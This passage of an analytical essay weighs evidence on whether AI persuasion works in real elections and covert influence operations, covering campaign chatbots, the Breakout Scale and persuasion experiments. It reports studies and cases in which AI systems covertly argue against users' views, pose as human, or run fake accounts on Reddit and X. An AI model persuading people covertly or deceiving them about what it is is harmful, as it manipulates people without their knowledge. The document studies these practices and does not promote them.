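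One candidate, Ace Parsi, did talk about it in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, calls himself "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block data centres that local people don't want. He used chatbots anyway because he saw them as another tool to make people feel "seen and listened to".

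The campaigns' goal differs from the one in the experiments, where researchers told every model to change the other person's mind. CBS News reports that the campaign chatbots recorded what voters cared about and "in some cases" tried to persuade them. Santalucia also describes "listening at a scale that campaigns have never listened at before". If a campaign mainly wants to learn which issues worry people in a district, its chatbot can succeed without winning a vote, and that shouldn't count as failed persuasion.

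The format may also have removed much of the AI's advantage. Carroll told NPR that the era of the long political text is over, and that Convos advises campaigns to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. If the later messages are similarly short, the chatbot has limits similar to those Hackenburg and colleagues imposed on some of their AI systems, which then did no better than coached debaters. Unlike a team of debaters, it could still talk to thousands of people at once.

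### Who wrote back

Tadepalli, citing CBS News, reports that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted responded to its chatbot. Other figures suggest this rate is normal or even fairly good. In Wisconsin, the group Defend Our Courts used a chatbot to support a candidate named Taylor in a 2026 court election. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that it had texted more than 1.1 million voters identified as undecided and that over 10,000, or about 0.9%, had responded.

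Santalucia told NPR that 5–10% of people respond. But he also said that his firm had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, which is about one conversation per 100 texts. Both can be true if the firm texted the same people several times, or if many of the replies were just requests to be left alone. The lower figure is safer for estimating how many voters had a real conversation.

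Tadepalli also writes that of the 1.7% who responded, "only 10-20% stayed engaged with the chatbot for an hour or more". That seems like a large share, despite the "only", because an hour is a long time to chat with a campaign. Santalucia gave NPR the same range for the share of respondents who exchange ten or more texts, and mentioned separately that some people talk to the chatbot for hours. Tadepalli's hour might also be the time from the first text to the last, which can easily include only five minutes of attention.

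Ten texts would be roughly comparable to a laboratory conversation, which lasted a median of six turns. If 1.7% of targeted voters respond and 10–20% of those reach ten texts, about one in 300 to one in 600 targeted voters has a conversation like the ones in the studies.

Tadepalli's evidence that the chatbots "didn't work" is about reach. A response rate measures how many people talked to the chatbot, not whether they changed their minds. Low reach is also not unique to AI. Civox, which tested AI campaign calls in the spring of 2024, told The New York Times (*The year of the AI election that wasn't*, 2024) that the pickup rate for automated calls was in single digits whether the voice was AI or human. Most people hung up on one candidate's AI calls in the first few seconds, before the argument started.

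### How many votes a successful chatbot would win

Suppose a campaign texts a million voters. As in Tadepalli's example 1.7% reply, and each conversation raises support for the candidate by 10 points on a 0–100 scale, about as much as the chatbots in Canada and Poland achieved with supporters of the other side. People who don't reply stay exactly as they were. The average change in the whole group is reach times effect:

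0.017 × 10 = 0.17 points

If one point on the support scale translates into one percentage point of vote share, and all 17,000 people who replied vote, the effect is 1,700 extra votes. That conversion rate could easily be too high or too low, because a large shift in support can leave a person's vote unchanged and a small one can flip it.

The American results allow a rough check of this assumption. The chatbot that argued for Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, and according to Futurism it convinced one participant in 21 (4.8%) to change their vote. The chatbot that argued for Trump had an effect of 1.51 points and convinced one in 35 (2.9%). These changed votes are only stated intentions, reported straight after a conversation, but the percentages are about as large as the shifts in scale points, or somewhat larger. The assumption therefore doesn't seem to understate the chatbots'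 success by a large factor.

Vote share is also different from the margin, the gap between two candidates. If all 1,700 voters switch from the opponent, one candidate gains 1,700 votes and the other loses 1,700, so the margin changes by 3,400 votes, or 0.34 points. If they would otherwise not have voted, the margin changes by about half as much.

The table repeats the calculation with the effects from the experiments, using a 1.7% response rate throughout. The margins assume that every persuaded voter switches from the opponent. For the British policies, the last column uses the 1.9 points that remained months later. For the elections, it assumes that a third of the effect remains after a month, as the researchers found with American voters.

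| Effect of one conversation | Change in vote share | Change in margin | Change in vote share after fading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.9 points (British policies) | 0.22 points | 0.44 points | 0.03 points |
| 10 points (Canada and Poland) | 0.17 points | 0.34 points | 0.06 points |
| 3.9 points (for Harris) | 0.07 points | 0.13 points | 0.02 points |
| 1.51 points (for Trump) | 0.03 points | 0.05 points | 0.01 points |

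Even these estimates are generous, because they assume the full effect of a laboratory conversation for every respondent, including those who only wrote "who is this?" If only the 10–20% who stay for a real conversation are affected, the effect in the Canadian and Polish case falls from 0.17 points to between 0.02 and 0.03, or 170 to 340 votes per million people texted.

To move the margin by four points, a campaign has to take two points of vote share from its opponent. If the effect is 10 points per conversation, one voter in five would have to talk to the chatbot, and if it is 3.9 points, about half of all voters would. No campaign in 2026 is known to have come close to reaching either share of voters with a chatbot.

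Still, a few hundred votes decide some U.S. House elections, so a chatbot that gained a campaign 1,700 votes could swing a close race.

### What a persuaded voter costs

A chatbot can cost less per vote than ordinary campaign methods and still win very few votes. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of persuasion in two steps, since a voter has to receive a message and then accept it. In two survey experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign ads once people were exposed to them. The researchers then simulated the cost of getting that exposure in real life, and estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaign methods. They also concluded that campaigns could expand the ordinary methods much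 more easily.

The texting figures show how both conclusions can be true. The cost per persuaded voter is the price of a text divided by the response rate and by the share of respondents who change their vote. With an invented price of 3 cents a text, and one respondent in 21 persuaded, this gives:

$0.03 / (0.017 × 1/21) = about $37

At the pro-Trump chatbot's rate of one in 35, the cost is about $62 per persuaded voter. If only a third of these voters are still persuaded a month later, the two costs triple to about $111 and $185.

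At $37 per vote, 100,000 votes would cost $3.7 million, which is little for a Senate campaign. But the campaign would run out of voters to text long before it spent that much. At about 810 persuaded voters per million texts, it would have to text over 120 million people, roughly three times the population of California.

Estimates for ordinary methods don't hold at every scale either. At $100 per persuaded voter, the $7 billion that advertisers spent in this cycle would have persuaded 70 million people, well over half the number who voted in the 2022 midterms. Additional ads in a race presumably persuade fewer people than the first ones, and each party wins back much of what the other gains.

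### What the polls can tell us

Tadepalli finds the polling evidence "most compelling". If AI messages had changed minds, he argues, there should have been a late swing towards the party that sent them, and the polls would have missed part of it. Republicans did most of the AI ad spending, so they should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, he writes, citing the Washington Post, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

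He doesn't say whether the four points refer to vote share or to the margin. Pollsters usually mean the margin. If polls showed a race tied at 48% each and the Democrat won 50% to 46%, they missed the margin by four points but each candidate's share by only two. The rest of this section assumes he means the margin.

The argument only works for voters who changed their minds after the last polls. If an ad won a voter over to the Republicans in September, the October polls would already count her as a Republican voter. Paxton's campaign and others were showing AI ads months before November, and by mid-October the Wesleyan researchers had found $137 million of the $187 million in spending they eventually identified. Nearly three-quarters of the identified spending therefore came early enough for the final polls to reflect any effect it had. The true share may be higher, since some of the ads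 the researchers added later could have been running for weeks.

Polls can also miss because supporters of one party are more willing to answer, or because pollsters misjudge who will vote. Suppose these problems alone would have made the polls underestimate Democrats by five points, but AI ads shifted the margin one point toward Republicans. The polls would still have underestimated Democrats by four points, as reported, even though the ads worked. Without a control group, nobody can rule this out.

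The table shows what an observer should believe after seeing a four-point polling miss in favour of Democrats, if polling misses in key races average zero and have a standard deviation of 3 points on the margin. The observer starts out giving even odds to a particular AI effect in favour of Republicans and to no effect.

| Supposed AI effect on the margin | Probability before | Probability after |
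|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 50% | less than 0.01% |
| 1 point | 50% | 38% |
| 0.34 points | 50% | 46% |

The standard deviation is invented, but any realistic value gives the same pattern. Tadepalli's evidence is very strong evidence against a Republican landslide caused by AI after the final polls. It is little help in detecting an effect of one point, and almost no help in detecting one of 0.34 points, the effect a chatbot as persuasive as those in Canada and Poland would have at the response rate he quotes.

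The direction of the polling miss is also weak evidence because Parsi and other candidates on the Democratic side had chatbots. The polls' underestimate of Democrats doesn't show that Republican AI ads won over nobody, just as it doesn't show that those chatbots won over millions of people.

### A test that a campaign could run

A campaign could make a fair comparison by randomly choosing which voters to text, but the effect would be too diluted to detect. The campaign would need about 700,000 voters in each group, and would have to learn how all of them voted, to distinguish a 0.17-point difference in vote share from chance.

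The campaign would do better to randomize only the people who reply to its texts. It could give half of them a chatbot that argues for the candidate and the other half one that only answers questions about where and when to vote, then survey both groups just before the election. A million texts would yield replies from 17,000 people. If one in ten of them answered the survey, each group would have 850 people, and the margin of error on the difference in vote share would be about 5 points. The survey could therefore detect an effect of 10 points, but not one of 1 or 2.

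A test like this would distinguish between the two readings of Tadepalli's claim. A shift of about 10 points would mean that the campaigns' problem was finding enough voters willing to talk, while a much smaller shift would mean that the conversations were less persuasive outside the laboratory.

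## Looking for an effect in covert influence operations

Campaigns have to worry about how voters will react to a chatbot or a fake video. People who run influence operations (coordinated attempts to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them) have less to lose, and some work for governments. They would have every reason to use AI persuasion if it worked outside studies. Tadepalli calls the operations that OpenAI has exposed "hilariously ineffective" and concludes that "even the most motivated and unscrupulous attempts at AI persuasion are ineffective".

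Tadepalli cites only OpenAI's first report for this, from May 2024. It came out 17 months before the first of the experiments in which AI systems beat champion debaters, so it is weak evidence of what a propagandist could do with those systems. Later reports are better evidence, and at least one describes an operation that did better than any in 2024.

### How an operation uses AI

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the people behind that operation were very likely in Russia, where OpenAI doesn't offer its models, and used VPNs to hide their location. They wrote their prompts in Russian, asked for comments mostly in English, and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clue that the writers were Russian.

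The comments promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed "expert community" with a street address in Israel. Its website claimed that Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky were among its experts and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles linked to these experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The website credited one of the copies, an article on migration, to an Australian professor of food science.

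The operators posted on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, using some accounts with the institute's logo and others that looked like ordinary users. To reach real people, they had ChatGPT write replies to Substack users' posts, usually asking them to follow the institute. One operator used it to write German posts criticising Ukraine and the German government for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" (lame duck). Another had it design logos for a dozen such channels.

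AI did only part of the work. The articles on the website did not come from OpenAI's models, and one of them called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", probably because translation software left the Slavic word for traffic light untranslated. Other operators have used AI for routine tasks. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who asked ChatGPT to write code for logging in to several social media platforms automatically and to polish their work reports.

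Some groups have since automated nearly all the work of a campaign. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of state-backed groups in China and Iran and two private Israeli firms. These groups and firms used Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, to build AI agents that opened fake accounts and filled them with political content. US officials told the Times that the agents handled every stage of a campaign, including coordinating the messages.

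### The Breakout Scale

Investigators usually can't tell whether an operation changed anyone's mind, so they look at how far its messages spread. They most often use the six-category scale from Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* (2020). For example, suppose someone secretly wants to stop the tram line from the earlier example and invents a story that tram batteries explode.

| Category | How far the operation spreads | The tram story |
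|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Stays in a Facebook group for motorists |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | The motorists also share it on X and Telegram |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Parents and pensioners share it too, on all three platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it | The regional newspaper runs it |
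| Five | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it | A candidate for mayor repeats it in a speech |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | The council halts construction |

The scale is quick to use because investigators need only public data, available as soon as a post appears. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* presents this as the scale's advantage, since analysts can gauge impact without measuring how the targets' behaviour changed. For Tadepalli's question, this is a serious drawback. The operation stays in Category One even if every motorist in the Facebook group reads the story and turns against the tram, but it reaches Category Four if the newspaper runs the story, even if all its readers laugh.

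### What changed between 2024 and 2026

OpenAI's first report covered two operations from Russia and one each from China, Iran and the Israeli firm STOIC. None rose above Category Two, according to The Decoder. Several generated replies to their own posts to make it look as if people were interested, and operators sometimes published ChatGPT's system messages by mistake, revealing that the text came from AI. CyberScoop reports that Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts and 32 Instagram accounts from the STOIC operation. The accounts, some of which had posed as Jewish students or "concerned citizens", had reached relatively few people.

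Five cases are also too few to support a general rule. Even if 45% of all AI-assisted operations reached Category Three or higher, a random sample of five would include none of them about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

But most of the later cases look similar. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI put a China-linked group of accounts it called "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One, finding "no evidence of breakout". It gave the same grade to a Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to try to turn Americans against data centres, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation*. Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* reports that X investigated suspected Chinese accounts posting on similar subjects and found a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, only 200 of which were posting in ways that could distort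 the debate about American AI and energy policy.

Handing the work to AI agents doesn't seem to have helped much either. IntelEye, one of the two Israeli firms in the New York Times investigation, bought 10,000 social media accounts and got about 1,000 of them working. Its agents posted for and against Benjamin Netanyahu before Israel's election. Co-founder Maor Sellek said the agents also commented on posts to boost engagement, but without much success. He said the project was defensive research, not an influence campaign, so he had a reason to play down its effect.

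The exception is the Burke Institute operation, which OpenAI placed at the lower end of Category Three, higher than any operation in the 2024 report. But its typical posts got few views, and the rating seems to depend heavily on its Telegram channels, which generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. ChatGPT wrote posts for one of them and drew logos for the rest, so it is hard to credit AI with most of their following.

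A Russian operation called Storm-1516 may have gone further. The day before the midterms, YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) reported that the operation had fabricated claims against three Democrats running for the Senate, and that allies of Donald Trump had repeated its earlier attacks on Kamala Harris and others. A false story that prominent politicians repeat belongs in Category Five. That would make the operation a success, but it isn't clear that AI contributed much. A fabricated scandal spreads because people want to believe it, and its author doesn't need to be exceptionally persuasive.

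So Tadepalli's figure is out of date, but the cases investigators have graded still fit his claim that AI-assisted operations mostly fail to find an audience.

Influence operations also failed to find an audience before they had ChatGPT. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta recalls analysing covert foreign accounts that Twitter had removed around the time Elon Musk bought it in 2022. Of their tweets, 592,333 had received no likes, and the most successful had 31,303 engagements. Getting strangers to notice a fake account was already the hard part, and better writing does little to help with that.

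Doppelgänger, a Russian operation that also appeared in OpenAI's 2024 report, tried to reach an audience through sheer volume in October 2026. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) describes how over 1,000 accounts on X pushed posts from more than 50 fake personas into busy conversations about politics and sport. The accounts produced an estimated 150,000 quote-posts in three days, roughly 3,000 for each persona, but the original posts still drew little authentic engagement. The quote-posts contained no text of their own, so the quality of the arguments doesn't explain why the operation failed.

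### The accounts that defended Nvidia

Tadepalli's other, more recent example comes from Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, which the Midas Project, an AI industry watchdog, published on 10 November 2026. The article identified more than 400 apparent sockpuppets, accounts whose owners pretend to be someone else. Their personas included day traders, a nurse's aide and a pencil-sketch artist. X listed about 80% of the accounts as based in the United States, nearly always with a warning that the location might be wrong.

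Since November 2025 the accounts had posted thousands of times on X, Bluesky and Reddit, mainly against the export controls that limit which AI chips American companies can sell to China. They also defended Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and attacked the AI company Anthropic for its views on safety. Dozens of the accounts replied more than 100 times in total to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who argues for tighter controls.

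Model Republic traces the network to Koios, an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz had earlier linked Koios to fake profiles that praised Serbia's president, according to BGNES's *Netanyahu's associates polish the image of Aleksandar Vucic's regime for a fee*. The accounts also promoted one side in Sudan's civil war, which suggests that Koios had several clients. Nobody has shown who paid for the posts about chips. Nvidia said it had only recently learned of the accounts and had tried and failed to find their source.

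Tadepalli also doubts that the posts worked. He asks if anyone has ever changed their mind because a "random no-name account" posted a clever one-liner, and answers "I doubt it", though he calls this evidence anecdotal. His guess is reasonable, but he doesn't mention that he notices only the bots on X that look like bots, and would mistake a more convincing one for a thoughtful stranger.

Later events don't show whether the sockpuppet accounts persuaded anyone. The accounts rushed to defend Huang over a report linking him to an alleged Chinese spy, and he was out of his job within days, as Yildirim (2026) reports in *Blame Game Unfolds in Nvidia's Alleged Spy Scandal*. His departure doesn't prove that they persuaded nobody. Trump did approve exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, but it would be unreasonable to credit the accounts with that decision.

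The case is a poor test of AI persuasion. Even 8,000 posts in a year would be only 20 per account, and many of the posts that Model Republic quotes are insults. One account answered the House China committee with "Peabrains". Another posted the same reply to a congresswoman three times in eight minutes. Tadepalli imagines a "Claudish" one-liner, but nothing about these messages suggests that they came from a frontier AI system told to win an argument with facts.

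A separate campaign for the same cause paid for an audience instead. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that over 80 influencers on X had probably received money to share pro-industry articles, including some that defended chip sales to China. *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts their combined following at 14 million, though many people presumably follow more than one. An influencer's followers have already chosen to listen, while a new fake account has no such audience, however well written its posts are.

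### Operations that nobody catches

Investigators can only assess the operations they find, and they probably find the clumsy ones more easily. Suppose 100 AI-assisted operations are running and 10 reach large audiences. If investigators find 60% of the failures but only 10% of the successes, they will report 54 failures and one success. Anyone relying on those reports would put the success rate at about 2%, when it is actually 10%.

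OpenAI's view is especially narrow because it mostly sees what people type into its own products, and groups that run open-source models on their own computers don't show up there. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described a Chinese programme of "Cyber Special Operations" that came to light because one user asked ChatGPT to edit status reports. OpenAI might have missed the programme if the user hadn't asked for that help. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI took the reports as signs of a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort.

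There are also fewer people looking for covert influence operations. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (August 2025) reported that the FBI, the State Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA had all cut the offices that exchanged information about foreign influence operations with private companies.

This can hide only so much. A big operation leaves more traces than a small one, and if a senator repeats a false story, journalists will try to find its source. As with the midterms, a huge effect would be hard to miss, but a small one could easily go unnoticed or fall within Category One.

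Some operations don't need to spread widely. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale suits operations that aim to go viral and is less useful for others. The Chinese programme used thousands of fake accounts to report dissidents' accounts to the platforms, according to MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026). This tactic succeeds if the platforms suspend the dissidents, even if it persuades no readers.

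One-to-one argument, where AI did best in the laboratory, would get the lowest grade. The AI accounts that researchers secretly ran on a single Reddit forum would count as Category One no matter how many people they had convinced. Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, is at the other extreme. It emails its AI-generated fakes to hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checkers and asks them to investigate, according to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. An article debunking a fake still shows it to new people, so the campaign can gain mainstream coverage even from journalists who don't believe the fakes.

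### A propaganda site before and after AI

A better test would compare the same propagandists with and without AI. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for DCWeekly.org, a website in a Russian-backed network that the BBC and Clemson University exposed in December 2023. The site's operators started using generative AI when it was already running, so the researchers could compare what it published before and after.

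Researchers examined nearly 23,000 articles from a Russian propaganda site and found that it had doubled its output, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. In a survey experiment, the site's AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as its older ones.

Some of the extra output could have other causes, because the operators chose when to adopt AI and may have hired more staff or received more money at the same time. The survey is better evidence about persuasion, but like other survey experiments, it doesn't measure how many people would have found the articles on their own.

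Publishing more articles helps a propagandist only if it increases total readership. Suppose the site publishes 1,000 articles, each with 50 readers, and persuades 2% of those readers, or 1,000 people. If it publishes 2,000 articles and each still gets 50 readers, it persuades 2,000 people. But if the same audience is spread over twice as many articles, each gets 25 readers and the site still persuades only 1,000.

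AI does make influence operations cheaper to run. C. Shawn Eib, head of investigations at Alethea, told Axios that AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer such services. A government that used to need a building full of writers can now hire a small contractor. This could lead to many more operations without making any one of them more convincing. The total amount of propaganda would then grow while the average grade on the Breakout Scale stayed low.

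An earlier survey experiment, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), also found no advantage for AI in written propaganda. It compared articles by real foreign propagandists with articles by GPT-3, a model from 2020. GPT-3's articles were highly persuasive, but they matched the originals only when a person had improved the prompt or picked the best results.

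Both studies tested articles, while the operations that OpenAI exposed mostly produced posts and short comments. None of these formats allows the long, fact-filled conversations that gave AI its lead over human experts, so the laboratory results gave little reason to expect such posts to be unusually persuasive.

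## Testing why the effect shrinks outside the laboratory

Tadepalli argues that the effect shrinks outside the laboratory because the experiments are "easy-mode persuasion". Participants have volunteered their attention, and he takes their willingness to talk as a sign that they don't hold their beliefs very strongly. The AI can write long, coherent paragraphs, and people trust it by default. A campaign's chatbot or a fake account on X isn't guaranteed any of these advantages.

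Researchers have tested how well AI persuades without some of these advantages, mostly in studies that Tadepalli doesn't cite. Its effect shrinks by roughly a third when it has to write short messages, and by about half when people are warned about its motives. The effect nearly disappears when the AI loses people's attention.

### How many people want to talk politics with an AI

The Chinese commentary *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (虎嗅网, 2026) summarises a *Science* feature on AI persuasion, published on 20 August 2026, that included a test of people's willingness to talk. Researchers at Yale bought Facebook ads that offered people a dollar to talk about politics with an AI. The ads went out to 8,000 people, and 73 exchanged at least two rounds of messages with it.

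The figure probably comes from Chen and colleagues, whose cost estimates depended on how many voters would receive a chatbot's messages.

The 73 people are 0.9% of the 8,000, a little over half the 1.7% who answered the campaign texts that Tadepalli cites.

But people can ignore an ad for reasons unrelated to whether they would talk politics with an AI. Some scroll past without reading it, and many sensibly distrust strangers who offer them money online. The same people might discuss politics with a chatbot they already use. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Whoever controls one of those chatbots can reach its users without buying ads.

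### Eight weeks with a chatbot that secretly argued

Kalla, a Yale political scientist who also worked on the cost estimates, tested such a chatbot by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that quietly argued against the user's original view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, but afterwards had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

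Eight weeks of stealth moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. (These are shares of people who picked a side, so they aren't comparable with points on a 0–100 agreement scale.)

Kalla assigned people at random, so the group whose views barely changed over eight weeks didn't hold firmer views on average than the group whose views changed a lot in one conversation. The difference must come from how the arguments reached them.

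The effect may have been small because users saw few of the chatbot's arguments. Many people can go eight weeks without asking a chatbot about economic policy, and the stealthy chatbot could argue only when they did. Or the subject may have come up often but the arguments were weak, perhaps because they had to stay hidden. The averages fit both explanations because they include everyone who got the chatbot, whether or not they mentioned the policy. Dividing 0.034 by the share of users who mentioned it gives the effect on those users, assuming the chatbot had no effect on anyone else.

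| Share of users who raised the policy | Effect on those users, in standard deviations | Compared with one open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.034 | 9% |
| 50% | 0.068 | 19% |
| 25% | 0.14 | 38% |
| 10% | 0.34 | 94% |

If only one user in ten raised the policy, hidden arguments worked about as well as open ones, but few users saw them. If everyone raised it, hidden arguments were less than a tenth as effective as open ones. Either way, the chatbot was no use for changing many people's minds about this policy. But if the problem was that few users saw the arguments, the same chatbot could be much more effective on a subject that people ask about every day.

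The estimate for stealth is also imprecise. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and chance could put two of them 0.09 standard deviations apart, or somewhat less after adjusting for people's starting views. The true effect could be zero or as high as 0.12, which is still a third of the open conversation's effect. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect probably had less time to fade than that of a hidden argument in the second week.

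Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That is reasonable for a chatbot that waits for the subject to come up, as his did. A chatbot that raised the policy unprompted, for example while helping someone plan a holiday, would get more chances to argue, but its users would be more likely to notice and switch to a competitor.

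### Whether participants hold weak views

The people whom the AI systems and debaters tried to persuade had signed up for research that paid £12 an hour, and they didn't choose which policy to discuss. Signing up is therefore poor evidence that they had weak opinions, since someone who wants the money may still feel strongly about an issue such as the monarchy.

Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. According to 虎嗅网, the *Science* feature opens with an extreme case. A 45-year-old British woman rated the idea of harsher penalties for peaceful protesters who block roads at 0 out of 100 before talking to Anthropic's Claude and 84.7 afterward.

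Most converts could have moved much less than that, since going from 45 to 55 is enough to change sides. Some people would also cross the middle after an unrelated conversation, because people's answers to the same question vary from one time to the next. The comparison with human persuaders is more reliable, since this noise should affect both groups about equally. The share of opponents who converted was 16.5 percentage points higher with AI than with human persuaders.

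But someone can oppose a policy, such as a higher pension age, without having a strong opinion about it or having thought about it much. AI's lead over humans was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among people who knew more (5.4), so Tadepalli may have a point about people who haven't thought much about a subject.

People recruited for their convictions provide a better test. Hopkins, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. An AI responded to the specific claim each person put forward. This reduced their confidence in the claim more than a control conversation or simply telling them it was wrong. Confidence fell the most among the strongest believers, although theirs also had the furthest to fall.

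The experiment with American voters found something similar. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that the chatbots shifted even people with strong partisan identities. But they shifted likely Trump voters by only 3.9 points, less than a third of the effect on British policies. If firm opinions explain that difference, they can reduce a conversation's effect by about two-thirds, though campaigns would still be very glad to have the remaining effect on every voter.

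None of these studies can include people who would refuse to discuss politics with an AI no matter how much they were paid. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such people may respond differently.

### Whether AI needs long messages

AI systems lost their lead over coached debaters when they had to write as briefly and slowly as humans. The restricted systems still raised agreement by almost 10 points, about 70% of the unrestricted systems' effect in the same experiment. Long messages therefore explain AI's lead over the debaters but less than a third of its total effect.

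The chatbots in Chen and colleagues' experiments also wrote little. One experiment asked whether undocumented immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. In the median conversation, the chatbot wrote 258 words in total over five turns. That is fewer words than the average reply from the AI systems that beat the debaters, but support for the policy still rose by about 13 percentage points.

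Even one message can have a substantial effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the paper on the *Science* experiment with 19 models, compares talking to an AI with reading a single 200-word message it wrote. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading its message, a difference of 2.94 points, so the message alone must have moved people by about 7 points (2.94 / 0.41). The same calculation for GPT-4.5, a newer model, gives almost the same result.

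Content seems to matter more than length. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued with people about conspiracy theories they believed. When told to be as brief as possible while still being persuasive, the AI cut its replies by about half and very probably kept at least half of its effect. It was much less persuasive when told not to use evidence or reasoned counterarguments.

But all these participants had agreed to read what the AI wrote. A 200-word message on a phone is easy to ignore, and a stranger who sends one may never get a second chance. Outside the laboratory, length could matter mainly because it stops people from reading at all, which these experiments didn't measure.

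### Whether people trust AI by default

Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether they were talking to an AI, though many may have guessed, since nearly 300 words arrived in less than a second. Chen and colleagues tested whether being told matters. Their chatbot told some people it was human and others it was an AI, and it was equally persuasive in both cases (the estimated difference was 0.00 on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.033). If people gave special trust to AI, pretending to be human should have made the chatbot less persuasive.

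*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which the label did matter, though for a different reason. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person, but an AI wrote all the replies. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded.

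In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many explained that it couldn't genuinely hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. They saw little point in arguing with something that would never give in, which is quite different from trusting it. This reluctance to argue may not extend to subjects people care about. Few people have built their identity around morning exercise, which could be why Chen and colleagues found no such difference on immigration.

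If Tomaino is right, fake accounts throw away one of AI's advantages by pretending to be human, because people argue back at humans.

Trust does matter when people have a reason to doubt the AI. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) studied 3,208 Americans who discussed housing policy or another political topic with an AI. Some first read a short warning that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Their attitudes changed 48% less than those of people who got no warning (95% range 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the AI would argue for made no detectable further difference.

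The warning reduced the change by only about 2 points on a 0–100 scale, but that may have been more than half of the actual persuasion. The AI nearly always argued against a person's starting position, and people who give extreme answers tend to give milder ones the next time anyway. A warning can't prevent that part of the change. However, participants read the warning just before they started talking, and one that people have seen many times would probably do less.

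People who read the warning didn't become significantly less trusting of AI in general, so they seem to have become wary of one kind of conversation. Knowing that an AI is trying to persuade you may not be enough to weaken its effect. In *Just the Facts*, telling some participants this did not detectably weaken the AI's effect on their conspiracy beliefs. Orchinik and Rand also mentioned slanted information in their warning, which may be what made people careful. They suggest that warnings could work differently for factual beliefs than for political attitudes.

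In a real campaign, opponents would try to make voters suspicious of a candidate's chatbot, and the campaign would find it hard to deny that the chatbot was biased. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a misconception they held on economic policy. ChatGPT was less persuasive when the researchers had portrayed it as politically biased.

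### The bots on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they can give its author a "delta". The people who argued with the bots hadn't signed up for a study, and the researchers hadn't told them they were talking to an AI.

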